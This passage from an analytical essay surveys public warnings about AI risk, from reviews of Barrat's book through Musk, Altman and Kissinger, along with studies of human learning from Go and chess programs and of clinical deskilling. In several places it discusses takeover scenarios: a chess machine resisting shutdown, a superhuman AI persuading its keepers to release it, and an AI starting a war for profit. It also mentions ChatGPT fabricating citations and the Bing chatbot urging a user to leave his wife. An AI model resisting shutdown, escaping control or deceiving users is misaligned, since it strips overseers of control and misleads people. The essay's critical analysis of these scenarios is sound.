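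Even so, he did not share Barrat's certainty. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and his own 2009 study had found that even the small group working on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when. He thought AI might be less transformative than Barrat expected. He complained mainly that only about half a chapter discussed what anyone could do. He suggested banning high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, but he didn't explain how this would prevent a superintelligence.

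Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the book for a US Air Force journal, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Kurzweil. Berke was less enthusiastic about Barrat, who drew "sinister conclusions" from Google's secrecy and DARPA's aims and imagined AI as a killing machine. Researchers in the 1970s had also predicted human-level AI within 20 years, and the date kept receding. Berke's best criticism was that none of the three books compared AI with earlier technologies that had caused great fear but had not led to disaster. One of Berke's examples was nuclear weapons, which fit Barrat's argument fairly well because Berke partly credited deliberate cooperation between states with preventing disaster.

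Berke also pointed out that AI was already difficult to control in ordinary products, well short of superintelligence. Engineers had to decide what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid a crash, and how Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should respond to a suicidal user.

Both reviewers discussed how probable the danger has to be before it deserves attention. Berke reports Barrat's answer that any probability above zero is enough, because even a small chance of extinction is more urgent than the near certainty that a self-driving car will injure somebody. But almost any disaster has a probability above zero, so this argument is no help in choosing between them. The Scientific American reviewer made a better case by comparing AI with a specific danger. He thought a major AI disaster was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and since NASA spent money on asteroids, AI risk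 should get much more funding than it did. His estimate was still a guess, but it was specific enough for readers to dispute.

### Later journalists

Barrat argued a case, though he interviewed people who disagreed with him. Some later journalists argued the same case, while others reported on the people who believed it.

Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) profiles Bostrom, whose dense book had unexpectedly become a bestseller. Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's claim that AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, but does not make the claim himself.

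Tim Urban argued the case in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. In the second part, he compared people with chimpanzees. A chimp can get used to seeing a skyscraper, but it can't understand that humans built it, or even that anyone could, because in its world anything so huge is part of nature. A superintelligence might do things equally far beyond us. The comparison explains well why people might fail to foresee what such a machine would do, but it gives no reason to think anyone can build one.

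Kelsey Piper was just as open about her position. She titled her December 2018 article for the news site Vox "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", and wrote it as answers to a newcomer's questions. Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, came closer to reporting in his 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which describes the people around Yudkowsky as well as their ideas. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark, which Barrat had also quoted, that an AI may neither love nor hate you but can find another use for your atoms.

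In February 2023 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported that, during a long conversation, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. This was good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not reliably predict. It was weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument, because a program trained to continue a text can produce a declaration of love without having a goal that the declaration serves.

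Ezra Klein, a columnist at the same newspaper, published "This Changes Everything" two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. He was struck by developers who thought AI might end in catastrophe and were building it anyway, and he wanted society either to adapt much faster or to slow the technology down. The developers Klein described talked freely about the danger, whereas Barrat had complained in 2013 that AI's makers avoided the subject.

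### What the executives said

The executives reached far more people than Barrat did, and most of them said far less.

| Who and when | How the harm would come about | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, October 2014 | Not stated | Not stated | Some regulatory oversight |
| Bill Gates, January 2015 | Not stated | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | Not stated |
| Sam Altman, early 2015 | A machine improves itself and uses resources that people need, in pursuit of some other goal | Probably decades away, but very uncertain | A new regulator, technical safeguards, money for research |
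| Steve Wozniak, March and June 2015 | Machines that think faster push slow humans out of running companies | No date in March; hundreds of years in June | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, July 2017 | An AI manipulates information, for example to start a war that raises share prices | Not stated | An agency that studies AI first and then makes rules |

At MIT in 2014, Musk compared AI to summoning a demon. In the stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. The comparison implies that AI's makers are too confident, but it doesn't explain what an AI would do or why they would fail to stop it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. Musk's own words were more tentative: he was "increasingly inclined to think"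 that there should be some oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". The longer quotation was published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined a few months earlier.

Musk's authority on the subject came partly from what he had seen inside AI companies. He said that he had invested in one of them, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology, and he credited the leading companies with taking great steps to ensure safety. A journalist asked the founders of Vicarious about this for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) and concluded that they were not considering superintelligence at all, which he found reassuring. Barrat would presumably have seen it as an example of the neglect he complained about.

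The same article was mainly an attack on Gates, who had just been asked on Reddit how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting everything on the internet might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* reprints his reply. Gates said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He did not say what the machines might do, and he ignored the question about encryption.

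Gates was more specific about the near future. He expected computers to be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and robots to be able to pick fruit or move a hospital patient (Design News, 2015). If machines took over many jobs soon after that, his "few decades" would put the danger around the middle of the century. Popular Science's main objection was that AI researchers did not expect superintelligence to arrive without their noticing, and one researcher it quoted said the field was far from building a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. This hardly contradicts Gates, who had put the danger decades away.

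Opinion at Gates's former company, Microsoft, was divided. A few days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. Horvitz had convened a panel of leading researchers on the subject in 2008 and 2009. Neither man gave enough of his reasoning in these remarks for a reader to choose between them. Entis (2015), in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, added Gates to a growing list of worried technologists, and he said much the same in another Reddit session a year after the first.

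Wozniak's interview with the *Australian Financial Review* in March 2015 prompted her list. Recent advances had won him over to Kurzweil's forecasts, and he now had no doubt that computers would take over from humans. Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* quotes his explanation of how this would happen. If people build devices to take care of everything, the devices will eventually think faster and "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". Joy had taken a similar account from Moravec, in which people lose out to machines through ordinary economic competition. Wozniak wondered whether humans would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on, and said that the thought had made him resolve to treat his own dog well. But according to Quartz, he also suggested that progress might stall once engineers had shrunk the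 transistor to the size of an atom.

Three months later, Wozniak had stopped worrying. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reported his remarks at a technology conference in Austin, Texas, where he said that humans would probably become the robots' pets and that this would turn out really well for humans. He said the robots would be intelligent enough to know that they had to preserve nature, which includes humans, and in any case would not be able to take over for hundreds of years. He still expected machines to be in charge, but he now thought they would treat humans well, on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine will care about nature. That assumption does not hold for Omohundro's chess machine, which would preserve nature only if doing so helped it win at chess.

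### Altman's blog posts

In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investment firm Y Combinator, published two blog posts, one on why people should fear machine intelligence and one on what to do about it. The posts are much closer to Barrat's book than to the other executives' remarks, and Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He helped found OpenAI with Musk at the end of that year.

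In *Machine intelligence, part 1* Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. The machine could wipe people out without being evil. More probably "it simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would kill them while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria harm. Altman then made Omohundro's point in terms of fitness functions, the measures of success that developers usually give programs to increase. Someone might one day choose "survive and reproduce" as the measure, and even if nobody does, surviving will help a program increase many other measures. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often increase their fitness functions in ways that nobody predicted.

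Altman refused to give a date and found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly speed up once software could improve itself, or it might be so gradual that people barely noticed. Human intelligence might turn out to rest on a few simple procedures running on a great deal of computing power, in which case researchers could be one discovery away. They could also be completely on the wrong track. He admitted that the previous 40 years had brought little progress on what seemed the really hard parts, such as learning and creativity. His answer is more careful than Joy's forecast from the growth of computing power, but it gives a government very little help in deciding when to act.

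Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, contains the most detailed proposal from any of these executives. He asked all governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. A new agency would search worldwide for groups that were training such a machine or seemed to be getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they did it. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of their code.

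Joy's inspectors would have had to find one person with the right knowledge. Altman thought a lone genius in a garage might succeed, but that a well-funded group of very able people was more likely to, probably with American companies involved. A large group like that has investors and lawyers who don't want to break the law, so his regulator would have a much better chance of finding it.

Altman had little faith in the safeguards. He expected them to catch accidental errors at best, because people would always be the weak link and a superhuman machine might persuade its keepers to let it out. Under his rules, the first such machine must not harm humanity directly or indirectly, should detect any other superhuman machine under development but take no action, and should otherwise have no effect on the world. A company would have no commercial reason to build such a machine, and its warning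 would be useful only if people could still stop the second machine. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement any of this. He wanted governments to pay for the research. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported that he told an audience in June 2015 that in Barack Obama's place he would commit about $100 billion to it. That was about 50,000 times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. In the same interview, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some great companies would emerge first.

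### Musk and the governors

Musk made his fullest case on 15 July 2017, before the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting* (2017). Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk said they would be able to do everything better than people, but he spent most of his answer on a larger danger. He thought people would not take it seriously until they saw robots killing people in the street.

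In the transcript in Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* (2017), Musk based his argument for early regulation on how regulation usually comes about. Bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later a government sets up an agency over the industry's objections. Musk thought this had been tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because they harm some people without destroying society. He considered AI a risk to civilisation itself, so he thought regulators would react too late. The argument is sound if AI does pose that risk, because regulating after a disaster is possible only if society survives it.

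Musk added a point about competition, which Morris (2017) singled out in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. A company that slows down to check that its AI is safe will lose to a rival that doesn't, and its shareholders will demand to know why it is falling behind. No company can therefore risk pausing alone, but a regulator can make all of them pause together. This would be a reason to regulate even if the danger were much smaller than extinction and superintelligence were far off.

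When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what leaders should do, Musk gave the only explanation in either of his speeches of how an AI could cause harm. An AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio, he said, could buy shares in defence companies, bet against makers of consumer goods and start a war. To start the war, it might hack an airline's computers, route a plane over a war zone and send the forces below an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk was thinking of the Malaysian airliner that a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not believe an AI had been responsible.

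The example follows Omohundro's pattern, since the war is a means to an ordinary financial goal. It also shows how a machine that can only send messages might still get people killed. But it falls well short of the danger Musk was describing. Such a war would be terrible but might not end civilisation, and a human fraudster with skilled hackers could attempt the same thing.

Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office trying to cut regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". If somebody announced that they had invented a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, he said, people would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He said he still didn't understand what kind of regulation Musk wanted beyond telling companies to slow down.

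Musk replied that a regulatory agency should first learn what companies were doing, and make rules only once it understood the situation. This answers Ducey's first objection, because a government doesn't need to understand AI before studying it. But Musk never named a rule, so he didn't answer Ducey's question about what the agency would eventually require. He also seemed to know already what the agency would find, since he said that once there was awareness, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be".

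Ducey could have used an example that Musk had given earlier in the session. Musk had warned the governors that regulations stay in force forever unless somebody repeals them, and said that many states had once required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every motor car. Legislators had made that rule early, when cars were new and frightening and nobody knew what they might do. Musk said governments should review their rules from time to time and remove those that no longer made sense.

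Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Musk expected AI companies other than his own to "squawk" about regulation and threaten to move to China. Musk did not believe the threat, since Boeing still built its aircraft in the United States despite strict aviation rules. The comparison isn't very close, because a software company can move more easily than an aircraft factory. Altman had answered the same worry by saying that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel out the American lead in talent.

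Hickenlooper was far more impressed than Ducey. He told NPR that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, and that the room had been so quiet "you could have heard a pin drop". He repeated Musk's case for early regulation and added that regulating an existing industry means taking something away from people who already have it. But when NPR asked him about the threat itself, he described attacks that would cut off a city's electricity or water. He already worried about such attacks as a cybersecurity problem, and they don't require superintelligence. He suggested that a bipartisan group of governors work on possible solutions.

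KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* cites critics who thought Musk was polishing his brand. He also met governors privately in Providence to discuss letting car makers sell directly to customers, which some states did not allow, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. Nevada, whose governor had invited him, had granted Tesla incentives worth $1.3 billion in 2014, as Rindels noted in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, and wanting fewer rules for selling cars is consistent with wanting more for a technology that might end civilisation.

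Fortune (2017) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was among those who criticised the speech. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected replies from five others. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, rejected a new regulator outright. He wanted research on AI systems that would monitor other AI systems, and better public education. Martin Ford, who wrote a book on robots and unemployment, called Musk's concerns legitimate but thought the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he feared that regulating immediately would let China pull ahead.

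Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating AI immediately. His concern was the "stupid AI" that already existed, with its biased decisions, threat to privacy and possible use in weapons. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought machines as intelligent as people were at least 50 years away. Walsh expected safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then, but he gave no reason for this.

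Musk could have accepted Walsh's estimate of 50 years and still wanted an agency to study AI, since the agency would cost little and might take a long time to learn what it needed to know. The estimate would be a much stronger objection to detailed rules, because legislators in 2017 would have been writing them for machines that nobody could describe.

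## Henry Kissinger on human judgement and statecraft

The executives mostly feared a machine that would act against people, but Henry Kissinger was more afraid that people would accept a machine's conclusions without question and lose the ability to reason for themselves. His June 2018 Atlantic essay, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, compared AI with the printing press, which had helped people share what they learned from observation until reason displaced religious doctrine. He wrote that the Enlightenment had begun with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, whereas the world now had a powerful technology "in search of a guiding philosophy".

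Kissinger thought the internet had already done some of the damage. In his view, people used it to look up facts for immediate needs and seldom asked what the facts meant, while politicians under pressure from many small groups had no time to reflect. He offered no evidence for this, but his three concerns about AI don't depend on it.

### Three concerns

Kissinger's first concern was that AI would produce unintended results. He thought machines were less likely to rebel than to misunderstand instructions, because a program lacks the context that people take for granted when they give them. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to talk like a 19-year-old girl. Its makers wanted friendly and reasonable language, but people don't agree on which words are offensive, and Kissinger doubted that anyone could define "offensive" for a machine. He mentioned that some technologists blamed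 a badly run experiment. Their explanation was reasonable, since some users had set out to make Tay say offensive things, which makes it a better example of sabotage than of misunderstood instructions.

He also asked whether people could tell early that a program was going wrong, before small errors grew into catastrophic ones. Microsoft caught the problem with Tay within a day because its racist tweets were easy to notice. Errors in a program that assesses intelligence reports could go unnoticed for much longer.

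Kissinger's second concern was about AI that does what its makers want. AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players with moves that nobody had thought of, and he asked whether such moves were beyond the human brain or could be learned from the machine. He also believed that AlphaGo's victories changed the purpose of the game, because Go players had always looked for lessons they could use in the rest of life, while the program only tried to win. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee Sedol, one of the players it beat, as saying that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he must study Go more. He retired three years after the match, partly because he thought he could never beat the machines, however hard he worked.

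The third concern was that AI might reach the right answer but be unable to explain it. Kissinger imagined a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and a child. If it could talk, he thought, it might truthfully say that it was following mathematical rather than human principles. He was also struck that AlphaZero had taken only hours to reach a standard of chess that had taken people 1,500 years. He said that every civilisation had found some way to explain the world, through religion, reason, history or ideology, and asked what would happen to people who could no longer explain theirs.

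People already use many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, which was reasonable because they could see its effects in a great many patients. An unexplained answer is much more dangerous when nobody can check it by trial. A president who receives unexplained advice to strike first in a crisis can't compare it with the results of a thousand earlier crises. Kissinger did not make this distinction, but it makes his worry much more persuasive for statecraft than for chess.

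Kissinger proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision. He did not say what the commission should decide or propose giving it any power over the companies developing AI. He thought governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effects on people. He also wanted developers to build answers to his questions into their work, though he admitted that he was as inexperienced in technology as they were in politics and philosophy.

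### Whether AI chooses its own objectives

Kissinger's boldest claim was that, unlike earlier automation, which finds the means to ends that people have chosen, AI "establishes its own objectives". AlphaGo's designers, however, chose its objective, winning at Go, and trained the program by rewarding wins and penalising losses. Kissinger contradicted himself later in the essay, where he complained that AI "knows only one purpose: to win" and expected it to win any game that people assigned to it.

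A game-playing program does find its own intermediate goals. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, distinguish these from the program's final goal. AlphaZero's final goal in every chess position is to get the best result it can, but its plan in a particular position also includes goals that serve the final one, such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. Nobody has to program these intermediate goals. Omohundro's chess machine, which resists anyone who tries to unplug it, is an extreme case.

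This correction doesn't undermine any of Kissinger's three concerns. The first, that a program may misinterpret instructions, assumes that people give it instructions, and he described the second and third dangers as arising when AI achieves "intended goals". A program's methods can surprise people as much as a new goal would. His conclusion that AI is "inherently unstable" is harder to defend. He reasoned that AI systems constantly change themselves as they take in new data, but developers can train a program and then stop it from learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo before the match against Lee.

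In August 2019, Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in *The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic, that AI does not have "independently developed intent or goals". This reversed the claim in Kissinger's 2018 essay, which they cited without mentioning the change. They also gave a better example of AI doing something nobody had asked for. Some driverless cars had begun to inch forward at red lights alongside human drivers, who often do this, although nothing in the driving rules the cars had been given suggested it.

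### Deterrence and arms control

*The Metamorphosis* also discusses nuclear deterrence, the subject Kissinger knew best. Under deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects ruinous retaliation, so each needs a fairly accurate idea of what the other could do. Arms-control agreements helped by letting the two sides monitor each other, which made a false alarm less likely to start a war.

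The three authors thought AI would undermine nearly all of this. A state might use AI to develop weapons and tactics in simulations that its rivals could not observe. Much of its advantage would then depend on the rivals' ignorance, and it would lose that advantage if it disclosed its capabilities in negotiations. Both sides would therefore have a reason to hide their capabilities, and neither would know what it was facing. The authors asked whether fear would tempt one of them to strike first.

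The argument about arms control is the stronger one, because inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count missile silos. Joy had run into the same difficulty when he proposed inspections in cyberspace. The argument about striking first overlooks that a state with brilliant new tactics would still have to worry about the missiles and submarines that survived its attack. Uncertainty about an enemy's strength can also make a government more cautious. Kissinger and his co-authors raised the point as a question and did not answer it. To support it, they would have had to show that AI could help a state find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces, and they gave no example of that.

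They dismissed anything like Joy's relinquishment, writing that the AI revolution was "unstoppable" and that attempts to halt it would hand the future to people with more courage. They made smaller suggestions instead. States should be able to disconnect an AI system from its network, auditors should correct AI that misrepresents human values, and a person should take part in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays. They had also discussed programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, because they expected many children to learn more from such devices than from their parents and teachers. This would do little to stop children from depending on the devices for everything else.

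*The Age of AI*, the book the three published in 2021, went further into how a war involving AI might unfold. In *Our AI Odyssey*, a review for Project Syndicate, the Harvard international relations scholar Joseph Nye (2021) explained that the three expected "nonhuman logic" to transform strategy. When two AI systems fight each other, people may be unable to predict how the systems will interact, even if each side has tested its own. Speed also matters more, so a government has less time to check whether an attack is real. These are better reasons to fear escalation than the secrecy described in 2019, because they apply even if both governments want to avoid a war. According to a passage that Gizmodo quoted, the three wanted the major countries to start discussing the strategic and moral implications before a crisis forced them to.

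The book also described how people might become dependent on AI without choosing to. They had come to rely on it "slowly, almost passively" to decide what to eat, what to believe and how to get places. The Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy had described the same drift. Because AI could make errors obvious to a child and fail to detect them, Kissinger and his co-authors wanted developers to show that a system was reliable before anyone used it. They also wanted professional certification and trained auditors. These proposals were much more practical than what the 2018 essay had offered.

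Kissinger also renewed his proposal for a commission. In 2018 he had wanted it mainly to connect AI with humanistic thought, but by 2021 it was also meant to keep the United States intellectually and strategically competitive. Schmidt's national security commission had just issued its report, but MIT News reported that Kissinger and his two co-authors had called for one with thinkers from many fields in an article for The Wall Street Journal. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, also for The Wall Street Journal, they wrote that the usual worries about privacy and biased data were well founded, but that the challenge to human reason was more fundamental.

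### The essay on ChatGPT

In February 2023 the three applied their ideas to ChatGPT in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, for The Wall Street Journal. They argued that AI was separating knowledge from understanding. Since the Enlightenment, scientists had built up knowledge in steps that others could test and teach. ChatGPT answered immediately, without sources, and not even its makers could say exactly how it reached its answers.

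Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. It produced a plausible list, but only one title was real, with the wrong date, and it had made up the rest. Kissinger was well placed to spot the errors. A student would have had to look up every title, and the fluent answer would have given little reason to do so.

Kissinger and his co-authors expected people to grow more dependent on AI. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, already affected people who used far simpler programs, and they expected it to be worse with a program that writes confidently. People who let machines do their thinking might lose some ability to think critically, write or design things. Kissinger and his co-authors asked at what point doctors would no longer feel comfortable questioning their software. They also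 imagined future leaders who had learned negotiation and military strategy from machines, and asked how people could use AI without handing over essential parts of strategy to it.

The essay suggested that countries whose models learned from different data might come to see the world and its dangers differently, though it added little directly about deterrence and arms control. It put the cost of training the largest models at over $1 billion each, and so predicted that a few institutions and a few superpowers would control them, at least at first. An adviser who relied on one of these models would also be depending on its owner.

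Parts of the essay are much weaker. Kissinger and his co-authors took quantum theory to hold that observation creates reality, and wrote that, if so, machines that observe at superhuman speed might change reality faster. Laboratory instruments have made quantum measurements automatically for decades with no such effect. They also asked what would happen if malice emerged in AI, but didn't explain how a system that had no intentions of its own in 2019 might acquire them.

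Their main remedy was education. They wanted teachers to show people how to question an AI's answers. They preferred strong cultural norms to legal enforcement as a way to limit people's reliance on machines to judge what is real, which is reasonable, since a law could hardly forbid people to believe a chatbot. But the certification and testing they had proposed in 2021 would have helped, because users who know how often a program produces fake references have a reason to check them.

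### How critics received the warnings

Nye called *The Age of AI* lucid and wise, but he wished the book had said more about how people could control AI at home and abroad. He asked how anyone would verify a treaty on AI weapons, and whether weapons that learn might find ways around its restrictions. The same complaint applies to everything Kissinger wrote on AI. Kissinger explained well why a problem was difficult, but he usually went no further than recommending that leading figures discuss it.

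Military reviewers disagreed about whether the book was worth reading. Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, a review for Joint Force Quarterly, found it a nebulous account of a decades-old issue. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, for the US Army War College, thought experts would find little new in it but recommended its discussion of national security. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* called it "stolid and unimaginative". The reviewer in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, from Issues in Science and Technology, admired the 2018 essay and regretted that the book lacked its alarm. The book's three authors had admitted in 2019 that they were not equally optimistic about AI, so the calmer tone may have been a compromise.

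The philosopher Yuk Hui disagreed with Kissinger more deeply. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) argued that AI was continuing the Enlightenment. Modern technology embodies a particular kind of rationality and spreads it wherever people use it, with or without philosophers. He said Kissinger had also left out the politics. Enlightenment ideas became universal partly because European powers used ships, maps and weapons to colonise other peoples. Hui connected Kissinger's gloom with Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, which dealt partly with Oswald Spengler, the German writer who thought that civilisations grow and decline like organisms. Spengler believed the West had made a mistake by teaching its technology to others, and Hui saw a similar unease in Kissinger as China caught up.

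Hui wanted technology to develop along more than one path. He coined "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture's technology fits its picture of the universe, and thought there could be many cosmotechnics. He pointed out that in physics an object accelerates when it changes direction as well as when it speeds up, so people could change where technology was going without slowing it down. The idea is attractive, but he did not describe any machine that would be built differently because of it.

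Hui's historical criticism is fair, but he described Kissinger as calling for AI research to become a national priority, when Kissinger had mainly asked the country to study what AI would do to people. Hui's argument also doesn't remove the practical problem of officials accepting conclusions they can't check, which is much the same whether it marks the end of the Enlightenment or its latest stage.

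The essay on ChatGPT attracted mockery. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* called the three authors "The AI Stooges" and Kissinger an alleged war criminal, and ridiculed anyone who expected democracy to fall to a program that couldn't do elementary arithmetic. It also noted that Schmidt reportedly had investments in military AI companies.

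Kissinger's record is a good reason not to defer to his judgement about how statesmen should behave in a crisis, although he also negotiated the first agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles, which counts in his favour. Schmidt's investments are a reason to check his claims about military AI with particular care. Neither has any bearing on whether people trust computers too much. If ChatGPT was bad at arithmetic, that supported the authors' worry, because misplaced trust does more harm when the machine is often wrong. In the longer version of the article, Gizmodo conceded that they had a fair point about automation bias.

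Others were more welcoming. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, written for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, called the essay important.

### Whether people can learn from the machines

Kissinger asked in 2018 whether people could learn AlphaGo's moves. Shin and colleagues answered much of this question using records of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from AI. For every position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's move. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 52, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

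The scores improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee. They rose sharply after that victory and the appearance of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection, and such moves began to come earlier in the game.

Novel moves also got better. Before superhuman programs appeared, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. These differences are small for a single move, but each player makes about 30 moves in this part of the game.

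Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then nearly every game has reached a position that the players have never seen. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the moves KataGo would have chosen.

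Shin and colleagues were cautious about the cause, and did not establish that the programs improved players by making them more adventurous. Using an AI program to rate moves also favours players who have picked up its style. But KataGo is far stronger than any human, so its ratings are a good guide to which moves win. The timing also makes it very likely that players learned from the programs.

Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that human chess players didn't have, and to teach them to people directly. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest in a position with lines it ranked lower, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that separated them. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI program play better and if it contained information missing from records of human games. They then turned the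 patterns they kept into puzzles.

The researchers gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which put them among the best players in the world. Each attempted a set unaided, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. The earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44.

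These percentages come from few puzzles. Three of the players had 12 in each test, and the fourth, who had 16, improved by one puzzle. Together, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. There was no control group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's help, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may have learned only to expect something odd. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but chose another.

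In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn on the side of the board where its king stood, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. A grandmaster who studied the plan could see its purpose but called it "not natural". In another case the teaching failed. A player found AlphaZero's move in the first test, but in the second test missed the move based on the same idea, which was to accept a loss of material in return for more space.

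This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Kissinger's third concern, since a machine that can't explain itself may still use ideas that people can understand with help. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that many human chess concepts could be found in the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But Schut and colleagues needed access to the program's internals, a game with clear rules, and four of the best players in the world, none of which a foreign minister would have when reading an AI's advice on a border dispute.

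### Whether people lose skills they stop using

Professional Go players have a strong reason to learn from AI, because the rules forbid using it during tournaments. Most people who work with AI can use it whenever they need it, so Kissinger's diplomats and generals are better compared to doctors who use AI every day. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

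In a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the AI software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The uncertainty range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season might explain some of the fall.

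Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same thing in their Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

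| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared here | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
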